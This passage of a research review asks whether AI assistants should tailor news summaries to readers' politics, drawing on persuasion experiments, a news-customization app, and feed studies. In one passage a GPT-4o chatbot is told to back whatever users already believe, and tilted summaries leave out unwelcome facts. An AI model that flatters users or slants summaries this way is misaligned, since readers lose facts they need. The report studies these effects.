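| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 (0.14) | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |
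| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 (0.28) | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 (−0.13) | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.17 |

These effects are modest. The largest, 0.28 standard deviations, would move a typical reader from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 61st. The evidence is weakest for the effect of the default version, because it was statistically significant for the whole sample but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

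The liberal version moved conservatives about as much as it moved liberals, so matching it to readers' politics made no difference. The conservative version clearly moved only conservatives, and a further analysis strongly supported the conclusion that it had no effect on liberals. One possible reason is that liberals resisted it. Another, suggested by Shu and colleagues, is that the conservative instructions conflicted with GPT-4o's leanings and produced a less persuasive text.

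Many people in this experiment happened to get the version that matched their politics, so the results allow a rough estimate of what tailoring would do. If all liberals had read the liberal version and all conservatives the conservative one, their opinions would have ended up about 0.38 points (roughly half a standard deviation) further apart than if everyone had read Wikipedia. If everyone had read the liberal version, the gap would have hardly changed, because both groups would have moved left by about the same amount.

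This estimate is probably too high for the assistants people use now. The partisan versions came from a model told to take a side, whereas in Princeton's audit, ChatGPT's memory shifted the slant of real answers by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Most readers also probably had no firm opinion about a 1919 strike, but readers would have more settled views on a story like Calder's.

Conservatives moved toward the liberal version, which is evidence against the claim that people reject facts presented in the other side's language. Liberals' indifference to the conservative version fits the claim better, unless a flaw in the text caused it.

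### One-sided summaries above balanced search results

In the history experiment, readers saw only the version the researchers gave them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the facts missing from a summary are on the same page. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral.

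A control group saw only the results. Everyone else also saw a 100-word GPT-4o summary of only the benefits or only the harms, either at the top or in the middle of the page. The summaries used only information from the results, so the groups differed only in what the page emphasized. This is like placing a slanted summary of Calder above the full list of twelve facts.

The next table compares each kind of summary with the control group on six-point scales. Positive numbers mean readers became more favorable to the product or practice, and the figures in brackets are in standard deviations.

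| | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| General attitude | +0.38 (0.25) | −0.40 (−0.27) |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (0.09), not significant | −0.35 (−0.21) |
| Views on policy | +0.06 (0.04), not significant | −0.34 (−0.23) |

A summary of harms changed readers' general attitudes, intentions and policy views, while a summary of benefits clearly changed only general attitudes. The summary's position on the page mattered less. Moving the harms summary from the middle of the page to the top lowered attitudes by a further 0.26 points, but moving the benefits summary had no significant effect on them. Position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views for either summary.

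The opposing facts were a few lines away and did not cancel the effect. This is some evidence against the defense, sometimes made for slanted summaries, that readers can check the sources. However, participants could not click on the results, and half finished the whole study in under five minutes. Someone who opens several pages before deciding whether to drink raw milk would probably be harder to sway. The benefits summaries also had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI.

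Xu and colleagues assigned the summaries without regard to readers' politics, so their results show the effect of one-sided emphasis, not of matching emphasis to readers' views. They also instructed GPT-4o to be one-sided. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models change the tone of a text without any such instruction. Four models summarized 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN, and a fifth labelled each interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the interview's in 22% to 26% of cases, depending on the summarizing model.

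About four-fifths of these changes were between neutral and negative, and less than 1% of cases were complete reversals. More summaries went from negative to neutral than the other way, so on balance the summaries were calmer than the interviews. The summarizers were GPT-3.5 and three small open models, all of them old by now, and some of the changes must be labelling errors. Sentiment is also different from slant, since an accurate account of protesters burning police cars is negative whichever side it favors. To show an effect on people, Alessa and colleagues cite earlier research on how a product's framing influences what consumers buy, which is not evidence about politics.

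### Using a reader's values to deliver unwelcome news

The best case for adapting summaries is that moral reframing might help readers accept unwelcome facts. *Morally reframed arguments can affect support for political candidates* uses the term to mean arguing for a position by appealing to the moral values of its opponents. For example, a supporter of military spending might tell liberals that the armed forces offer poor people a way to get ahead.

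A reframed summary for supporters of the Calder deployment would credit the police for the peaceful protests, whereas the tilted summary left those protests out. Evidence that reframing works therefore doesn't support tilting.

Most of this research relies on moral foundations theory, according to which liberals base their moral judgments mainly on care and fairness, whereas conservatives also give much weight to loyalty, authority and purity. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) describes the original environmental experiment, which Feinberg and Willer published in 2013. Some participants read a message about caring for natural habitats, and others read one about keeping places pure that described pollution as disgusting. The purity message did more to raise conservatives' concern for the environment,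 their support for environmental laws and their belief in global warming. A later study in Turkey also found that a purity message narrowed the political divide in environmental attitudes.

Kim and colleagues then ran their own preregistered test with 705 US adults. They wrote three short messages that appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, and checked in a pilot study that most people could identify the intended value. None narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an ordinary environmental message did, either in intentions to conserve or in willingness to receive more information. The messages may have been too slight, since each added only a little moral language to standard advice about recycling and driving less, but an assistant rewording a sixty-word summary can't add much more.

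A second replication also failed. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko et al., 2016) reported that appeals to patriotism and civic duty reduced the political divide over conservation. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated the work in two studies and found that framing environmental appeals around conservative values did not bridge the divide in attitudes or intentions.

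The largest study in this area offers more support for reframing, but not for tailoring. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy among 31,324 US residents. One of the most effective was asking people to write about whether America's natural world should stay pure and sacred, which raised financial support for climate causes by 6 percentage points overall and by 7 among Republicans. The control group got no message, so part of this effect may come from spending time on the subject rather than from the moral language.

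Everyone assigned to the purity exercise got the same text, whatever their politics. If one wording can reach Republicans and still work for the whole sample, an assistant could use it in the default summary without guessing anyone's party. In the Calder case, crediting the police for the peaceful protests need not put off opponents of the deployment.

Messages based on a wrong guess about a reader's values can also backfire. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people that compared messages based on a person's actual top moral value with messages based on a wrong assumption about it. Most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages that matched a person's actual top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern and support for climate policy across the political spectrum,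 but messages that assumed the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

This is a serious problem for adapting to inferred views. Even if an assistant correctly identified a reader as conservative, it would often pick the wrong value if it chose language about purity because conservatives are supposed to like it. Better guesses about party wouldn't help much, because party is a poor guide to the value that matters most to a person. An assistant could ask readers about their values, but few would want to fill in a moral questionnaire before reading a news summary.

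Reframing experiments with actual news are rarer. Jeng, Kasangu and colleagues (2025), in *The role of GPT as an adaptive technology in climate change journalism*, had a GPT model rewrite *Washington Post* climate stories in a tone that was frightening, neutral, or a mix of fear and hope. Among their 300 participants, the mix led to stronger intentions to help the environment than the neutral tone did, at least when it came with an AI-generated summary. But the reframing was emotional, not moral, and the study didn't compare versions that fit a reader's politics with versions that didn't.

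Nearly all of these studies measure support for a cause, which is what campaigners want to increase. The case for adapting news summaries depends on a narrower effect, that readers come to believe, or at least remember, true and unwelcome facts they would otherwise have dismissed. Feinberg and Willer's result on belief in global warming is evidence of this kind, but the failed replications measured attitudes, intentions and interest in learning more. The case for reframing news is therefore weak more because researchers have hardly tested it than because they have refuted it.

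### Knowing the reader compared with giving more facts

Studies of deliberate persuasion give a better estimate of how much more persuasive an AI is when it has information about its audience. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

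The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. The simplest gave the model the participant's initial rating and explanation for it. The other two used this information and nine personal details, such as age, ideology and party, to train the model or to select its most promising replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point.

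Facts made much more difference than knowing the participant did. Under the basic instruction, "Be as persuasive as you can", the models moved people by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 when they were told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Across the eight strategies tested, each extra checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, so the total gain from knowing the participant was about the same as the gain associated with one and a half more claims. Models told to use moral reframing were significantly less persuasive than those given the basic instruction.

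These results should reduce both the fear that an AI can use what it knows about its users to talk them into anything and the hope that it can use that knowledge to explain things much better. They are less reassuring about tilted summaries, which persuade mainly by controlling which facts a reader gets. If people are persuaded mainly by facts, leaving out the burned police cars or the fall in violent crime could affect readers more than any choice of adjective.

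Telling a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts also made it less accurate. Its claims were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. A summary of known reports leaves less room for invention than an open-ended argument does. A summary is probably also less persuasive than a conversation. In the same experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and a summary is more like the message.

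The 0.43-point figure also doesn't measure mirroring, because Hackenburg and colleagues chose each model's position without regard to the participant's own view and used personal information to argue for it. An assistant that tailors news would base its position on the reader's view.

An experiment on the 2024 US election is closer to that situation. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that campaigned for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points toward him on a 100-point scale, and Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points toward her. A chatbot that backed a person's own candidate had little effect, but people who talked only to that chatbot missed the opposing case, which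 might have moved them by a few points.

In the history experiment, by contrast, versions that matched readers' politics did change their opinions. The most likely explanation is that partisans could hardly become fonder of Trump or Harris, whereas few readers had strong feelings about the Seattle strike. This fits the finding that the benefits summaries had the most influence on people who knew little about the topic. It also fits results from Canada and Poland, where, according to Science News, chatbots moved people about ten points toward the candidate they liked less. If this is right, tailored summaries would have the most influence early in a story, before readers have formed an opinion. In Calder, that would be the Monday of the order rather than the Friday of the hearing.

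### What people learn from a chatbot that agrees with them

An assistant could leave its readers badly informed even if it doesn't change their opinions. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested for this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 UK residents to rate how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Participants then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

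Doing research made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones. This improvement was 0.26 on the researchers' measure, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users.

A second experiment, with 1,711 people, is more relevant to tailoring. Some participants used GPT-4o with its default instructions, while others used a version told to support whatever the user already believed. A third version argued for a randomly chosen side. Participants learned roughly the same amount from all three.

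This is probably the best evidence that a sycophantic assistant need not make people less informed, but it does not transfer easily to news summaries. The participants had an assignment, several minutes per topic and the chance to ask follow-up questions. A model can also support someone's opinion on immigration and still give the right figures when asked. Someone who reads a tilted summary of Calder has no reason to ask about the crime rate, because the summary gives no sign that it fell. In the number-rule experiment, people became more confident in wrong answers when a chatbot supplied only examples that fitted their guesses.

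### The experiments nobody has run

None of these studies gave people a default, matching or opposing summary of the same news story and then tested which facts they remembered. The history experiment had suitable versions but measured opinions. The UK experiments did measure knowledge, but they used conversations instead of summaries. In a good test, researchers would ask supporters of the Calder deployment how many protests ended without an arrest, and ask opponents what happened to the police cars. They could also measure whether the two groups can agree on a basic account of events, which is the main concern of people who want everyone to get the same summary.

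The lack of long-run evidence is a bigger problem. Shu and colleagues measured opinions immediately after people read each text. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The effects in the US election experiment were also weaker but still detectable after a month. Goldwert and colleagues tried to contact participants again after two weeks, but only a quarter responded, too few to detect lasting effects.

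Even a well-designed follow-up of this kind would measure only how long the effect of a single exposure lasts. People who use an assistant for news might read several summaries a day for years, and if the assistant tailors them, most would lean the same way. Small effects could then add up, especially if people read each new summary before the effect of the last one has faded. The effects could also level off once readers reach the opinion the summaries support, or shrink as readers learn to discount the summaries. The eight-week field experiment on covert AI persuasion found little effect on political views, which is some reason to doubt that the effects add up quickly.

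## Field experiments on customized news and personalized feeds

In most framing experiments, researchers give people a text and question them minutes later. Ordinary readers choose what to open, stop when they get bored and come back the next day. Economists have studied this kind of reading with a news app that rewrites stories at the reader's request, and other researchers have altered people's social media feeds for one week to three months. The app study is the closest so far to a field test of adapted summaries. Some of the feed experiments were larger and ran longer, but they changed which posts people saw without changing their wording.

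### An app with eight versions of each story

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, built a phone app called TailorMadeTimes. The app collected new Associated Press (AP) stories every hour, and GPT-4o wrote up to eight versions of each. The Regular version was a summary of about 300 words. The others were Liberal, Conservative, More Positive, More Negative, Entertaining, Less Complex and Facts Only. The Facts Only version cut opinions and loaded adjectives. Moving a slider changed the version of every article but not the selection of stories.

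One February 2025 story covered Republican lawmakers' unease with Elon Musk's overhaul of the government. The Conservative version described their "thoughtful concerns" about "ambitious" reforms, while the Liberal headline referred to "Bipartisan Criticism for Overreach".

The researchers told GPT-4o not to omit or invent facts. To check 59,092 article versions, they had a language model pick out each one's core facts, meaning who did what and why it mattered. Liberal versions kept 98.0% of the core facts in the Regular version, and Conservative versions kept 96.8%. Background facts could vary, so the result for the tilted Calder summaries would depend on whether the burned police cars counted as core or background. Still, the political versions in TailorMadeTimes slanted the news mainly through wording, and only mildly. When people compared a political version with the Regular one, they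 correctly identified the slanted text about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In December 2024, Chopra and colleagues measured demand for such an app by describing it to 5,005 Americans. Of those who heard about an app without sliders, 6.8% downloaded it, compared with 9.6% of those who heard about the sliders, an increase of about 40%. The rate was almost the same whether the sliders included the political versions (9.4%) or Facts Only (9.7%).

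Chopra and colleagues take this as a sign of demand both for adding opinion to the news and for removing it. But everyone who heard about sliders could also make the news simpler, more cheerful or more entertaining, and no group had only these nonpolitical options, so the political versions may not have attracted anyone. People who downloaded the app also showed little interest in it, using it for an average of two minutes on the first day and much less after that.

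### What people chose over ten days

In the main experiment, 3,478 people downloaded the app in two waves, in late 2024 and early 2025. For ten days, the researchers paid them a dollar for each day on which they read at least three articles, whether or not they used the sliders. They read for about four minutes a day on average. They could then use the app for another ten days without pay.

Participants learned about the sliders only after installing the app and logging in, so those who got them were no keener on customization than those who didn't. About 1,500 participants had sliders, half with the political versions and half with Facts Only. The other 2,000 or so formed the control group, and each of them got one of the eight versions at random for every story, with no label and no hint that other versions existed.

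People with the political sliders spent 37% of their reading time on the Regular version, 17% on Liberal and 8% on Conservative. Most of the rest went to Entertaining, Less Complex and More Positive, and only 2% to More Negative. Liberal got more time than Conservative partly because the sample had more Democrats than Republicans. Democrats spent 24% of their time on Liberal, and Republicans spent 25% on Conservative. Hardly anyone used the sliders to read the other side's version of a story. People who didn't vote spent 8% of their time on the political versions, compared with 27% for voters, and preferred news that was more entertaining or easier to read.

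Where Facts Only replaced the political versions, it took up 46% of reading time, and the Regular version's share fell to 18%. Democrats and Republicans used Facts Only about equally. People who were dissatisfied with the news before the experiment used it most.

Some people do want slanted news, but they are a minority even among partisans who can get it by moving a slider. The 46% figure is harder to interpret. It doesn't show that people prefer facts to agreement when both are available, because no participant could choose between Facts Only and a version slanted toward their own side. The name "Facts Only" may also have raised the figure, because few people would say they want something other than the facts, and the Regular version was already a sober summary of AP copy.

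When Facts Only replaced the Liberal and Conservative versions, the time spent on the other options barely changed, so Facts Only must have taken up most of the time that would have gone to the political versions. Perhaps many people choose the version from their own side because they expect it to be more accurate, and drop it when another option is more explicitly presented as accurate.

Most people experimented with the sliders at first and then left them alone. Even a perspective that readers openly request can therefore become a setting they rarely reconsider.

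### Readers who did not know which version they had

The sliders let readers choose a perspective openly, so the time they spent on the political versions can't justify guessing anyone's politics. If anything, it counts against guessing. Republicans in this experiment chose the Conservative version for only a quarter of their reading time, so a system that always gave it to them would usually have gone against their choice, even if it had identified every Republican correctly.

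The control group is closer to silent adaptation, because its members read slanted news without knowing it. Their behavior revealed little about their tastes. After the payments stopped, they spent similar amounts of time in the app whichever version they had. In the second wave, the shares for the six nonpolitical versions ranged from 12% for More Positive to 21% for Facts Only. More Negative was nearly as popular as Facts Only, although people with sliders almost never chose More Negative.

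This is a problem for any system that learns from what people read. A system that looked only at reading time would conclude that people like alarming news about as much as plain news. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, found a similar gap on Facebook, where participants followed news pages that were more partisan and less reliable than the mix they described as ideal. When the researchers gave them a list of outlets to follow or unfollow with one click, 73% of those who got the list without further information changed which outlets they followed. Across all the groups that got the list, the average slant of the pages people followed fell by 0.24 standard deviations, about half the difference between partisans and independents. Some of this change was due to the design of the list, which was balanced, and people rarely added pages from outside it. Even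 so, a guess based on the pages these people used to follow would have made them seem more partisan than they wanted to be.

Some control readers in TailorMadeTimes also happened to get the slant they seemed to want. Before the experiment, participants had said whether they found the news too liberal, too conservative or too opinionated. Those who found it too liberal did not use the app noticeably more if they got the Conservative version, nor did those who found it too conservative if they got the Liberal one. But those who found it too opinionated used the app about a fifth of a standard deviation more if they got Facts Only, even though they weren't told what they were reading. So the appeal of Facts Only can't be due entirely to its name.

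These comparisons come closest to testing whether a real news product attracts readers by matching its slant to their politics without telling them, and they show no sign that it does. The evidence is weak because each version had only about 250 readers, too few to detect a modest effect. A better test would deliberately give half the readers unlabelled versions that match their politics.

Customization made people more satisfied with their news, by 0.19 standard deviations with Facts Only and 0.09 with the political versions. But the comparison is with the whole control group, including some readers who got a version that hardly anyone would choose. The less satisfied control readers were those who got the Conservative, More Negative, More Positive or Entertaining version. Those who got the Regular, Less Complex or Facts Only version were about as satisfied as people with sliders. Giving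 everybody a plain summary apparently worked nearly as well as letting everybody choose.

### Why the app left polarization and knowledge unchanged

Chopra and colleagues measured two kinds of polarization. Affective polarization is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. Issue polarization is how consistently people take one side's positions, here on trade, policing, sexual harassment, immigration and guns. Customization changed neither, and the estimates were precise and close to zero. It also had no clear effect on scores in a 15-question quiz about stories in the app, on which control readers averaged 8 correct answers.

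These results are reassuring about mild slant that readers choose for themselves. But a partisan with the political sliders spent only about a minute a day on text from their own side, or ten minutes over the whole paid period. Control readers saw more slanted text, since those with a political version read nothing else in the app, and their polarization didn't change either. However, random assignment gave many of them the opposing side's version.

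The quiz result is less informative because the researchers had designed the app to prevent summaries from omitting facts, which is one way a summary can leave readers badly informed. If every version of the Calder story mentions the burned cars and the peaceful protests, readers of every version can learn about both. The null result suggests that slanted adjectives don't stop people from learning facts, but it can't show what happens when the facts are missing.

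### Slant that readers know about

An earlier experiment by three of the same economists did involve missing facts. In 2021, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, reported that a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Boston Herald* ran one article with both numbers and another with only the job losses. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) told people about the report and one of the two articles, then offered them a free weekly newsletter of *Herald* stories. A second experiment concerned a Republican healthcare plan. The one-sided article reported that more than 20 million people would lose insurance but left out that the deficit would fall by more than $100 billion.

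The table shows how many percentage points the one-sided article raised or lowered the sign-up rate, compared with the two-sided article, which gave both numbers. In the groups where demand clearly fell, about 18% to 19% of people signed up after the two-sided article.

| | Left out the fact that helps Democrats | Left out the fact that helps Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | −8.6 | −2.6, not significant |
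| Trump voters | +0.5, not significant | −5.2 |

Demand for the news fell when an omission hurt the reader's side but mostly did not fall when it helped. Both groups of voters rated the one-sided coverage as less accurate, whichever side it favored, so readers who cared only about accuracy would have wanted it less in every case. Demand also didn't clearly rise when the omission favored the reader's side, as it should have if readers wanted only agreement. Using a simple model of the choice, Chopra and colleagues estimate that readers gave the two motives about equal weight.

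The newsletter experiment complicates the optimistic reading of TailorMadeTimes. It suggests that people choose news from their own side partly for reasons other than trust, so some demand for slant would remain even if they had a credible factual option. It also suggests that a company gains little by leaving out unwelcome facts, at least when its readers know about the omissions. Readers of tailored summaries normally don't, so most of this pressure for accuracy disappears.

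### The filter-bubble claim

In 2011 the writer Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" for personalization that shows people mostly material they agree with. This supposedly happens through a feedback loop in which people click on posts they agree with, and the software infers their preferences from those clicks and recommends more of the same. This is then said to make people more extreme or more hostile to the other side. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish a filter bubble from a "rabbit hole", where the recommendations also become more extreme over time.

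Exposure is worth examining first, because the loop could exist without affecting anyone's views. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) draws on data from all active adult Facebook users in the United States in mid-2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 14.7% from the other side. The rest came from sources without a clear lean. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their feed from their own side.

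That is lopsided, but most people still see some content from the other side, and the software is only partly responsible for the imbalance. Capozza and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook study in which users' own choices did more than the ranking to limit their exposure to the other side's news. News of any kind made up only 6.7% of the median user's Facebook feed.

### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

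For a 2021 paper, the economist Ro'ee Levy tested whether exposure to news changes people by offering randomly chosen Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative outlets. Chopra and colleagues summarize the result as evidence that Facebook's algorithm limits exposure to news that challenges users' views and so reinforces polarization. The experiment is also one of the main pieces of evidence that what people follow can affect how they feel about the other party.

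The largest experiments came during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from users' own political side from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. The other side's share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and sources without a clear lean gained more. The researchers found no effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarization, issue positions and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. However, users became somewhat more likely to react to the posts they still saw from their own side.

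Another team in the same project replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for some of the 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users in its experiment. Capozza and colleagues report that these people spent less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw more content from ideologically mixed sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds sharply cut their exposure to political news, again with no detectable effect on attitudes.

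Liu and colleagues instead made recommendations more slanted. Because YouTube doesn't let outsiders alter its software, they built a site that looked like it and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched, while others got three. In total, 8,883 people took part across four experiments, including one on rabbit holes.

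The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points. But opinions barely moved. The few significant shifts were 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and appeared in only one of the three experiments on filter bubbles. This is good evidence against claims that people radicalize in an afternoon. It is weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing, since sessions averaged 23 minutes and the treatment changed only one recommendation in four.

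The first video had more influence than the recommendations. The later opinions of moderates assigned a liberal first video and those assigned a conservative one differed by two to three times the smallest recommendation effect that the experiments could reliably have detected. The first video is probably a better comparison for tailored summaries than the recommendations are, because the assistant, rather than the reader, picks a tailored summary's slant.

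### Two experiments on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. They paid users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of views about policy and current news. That would move a median person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

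People who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, hardly changed their views. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm led people who switched to it to follow more conservative activists, and when people turned it off, the accounts they already followed stayed in their feeds. This could also explain why the Meta experiments, which took personalization away from people who had had it for years, found no effects.

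The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest and may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Adjusting for the measured differences did not change the results.

The algorithm gave both Democrats and Republicans a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed did, so it was more like a default summary with a slant than a summary that follows each reader's politics. Opinion moved right overall, mainly among Republicans and independents. The experiment shows that a slanted feed can shift opinions on current events in seven weeks, but it doesn't show what matching the slant to the user would add.

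Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how much hostile political content X users saw in their feeds. Their browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed attitudes such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. During the 2024 campaign, it moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. The intervention lasted a week, and 1,256 people completed the study. *Science* published it in 2025 under a new title.

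Afterward, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those shown more were 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than two points out of a hundred, and the margins of error around both results extend almost to zero. But the two results are in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause hostility, and ratings made while scrolling showed the same pattern.

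Most participants (74%) reported no impact on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that users basically couldn't notice the reranking. Personalization that people don't notice can still affect them, however slightly, which matters for the argument about consent.

### Why some experiments changed attitudes

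The results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the effects on X were about 0.1 standard deviations and the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could confidently rule out only effects larger than 0.12. But the Facebook estimates were mostly within 0.03 of zero, so the difference between the platforms probably isn't just noise.

Part of the difference seems to come from what the researchers changed. Agreement and hostility are distinct, though they often go together in a feed. On Facebook, Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from a user's own side by a third, but the share of uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to the hostile posts they targeted by 91%. If people come to dislike the other party mainly because they read attacks on it, the Facebook intervention barely reduced the cause. The two teams defined hostile content differently,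 so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is large.

The amount of politics also differs. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people whose feeds contained at least some politics, and on average about a third of the posts they viewed were political. On Facebook, even a large change in the mix of sources only slightly changed a person's total news, most of which came from television, friends and other websites. Nyhan and colleagues give this as one likely reason for their null result, along with the difficulty of persuading anyone during a bitter election.

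Some attitudes are also easier to change than others. The algorithm on X shifted opinions about the war in Ukraine and the Trump investigations but not party loyalty, which many people have held since they were young. An experiment that measured only loyalty and hostility toward the other party would have missed the effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Facebook researchers also measured issue positions.

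Finally, adding personalization may not simply have the opposite effect of removing it. Gauthier and colleagues have direct evidence of this, though only from one platform and one set of questions. Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and warn that increasing it might have a larger effect. An assistant that started tailoring summaries would be adding personalization, so experiments that added it are more relevant than those that removed it.

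### From choosing stories to rewriting them

A personalized feed doesn't change the articles themselves or completely remove the other side's content. Facebook users with unaltered feeds in the like-minded experiment still got a fifth of their content from the other political side. A conservative in a fairly strong bubble might see six posts about the burned police cars in Calder and one about the peaceful protests, but someone who reads only the supporter's version of the summary learns nothing about them.

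Many readers won't follow the links in a summary. Capozza and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Google's AI summaries reduced clicks on ordinary search results by about 40%. A summary can therefore replace both the article and the list of alternatives. In that respect, it is more like switching news sources than reordering a feed. When researchers paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month, the viewers became better informed and several of their attitudes moderated, although the effects largely faded after the payments ended. Those viewers got different facts for hours at a time, which is much more exposure than a daily summary provides.

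Other differences make summaries look safer than feeds. An AI summary is usually calmer than the posts on X, and in the browser audit it was often less angry than the article itself. If hostile language is what makes people dislike the other party, a slanted but polite summary may do little of that harm. A summary also doesn't subscribe the reader to anything, so it mostly lacks the means by which X's algorithm had lasting effects. That could change if an assistant recommends sources based on the reader's politics, as ChatGPT and Grok did with simulated users.

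The feed experiments are fairly good evidence that tailored summaries would not quickly make people more partisan or more hateful, and the null results from TailorMadeTimes support the same conclusion. They are weaker evidence about opinions on a new event, since the X experiment found such opinions shifting within weeks. They provide almost no evidence about whether readers would know that most of Calder's protests ended without an arrest, because they mainly measured people's political feelings and beliefs, and the one careful news quiz came from an app that kept the core facts in every version.

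## How readers judge bias and what they say they want

Developers can ask readers whether a summary is fair, but the answers will reflect the readers' politics as well as the summary, because people's politics affect what they see in a text. The answers are still easy to collect and hard to dismiss, since a summary that half the public considers biased has failed in an obvious way.

### The hostile media effect

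The hostile media effect is the tendency of partisans on both sides to see the same balanced report as biased against them. In the original experiment, reported in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of network television news from September 1982 about the massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Lebanese militiamen had entered the camps, and much of the coverage was about how far Israel was responsible.

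Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. All watched the same six segments and then answered the same questions.

| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
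| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Vallone and colleagues found evidence of two causes. One is that partisans compare a report with what they already think is true. Someone convinced that Calder was in chaos may see equal attention to the peaceful protests as a distortion, even if they remember the report perfectly. The other is that partisans notice or remember different content, as the second and third rows suggest. The groups' ratings of bias still differed after the researchers adjusted for what each student thought the programs contained, so differences in perception can't fully explain the gap.

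In both partisan groups, students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their side, perhaps because they could think of more things the reports had left out.

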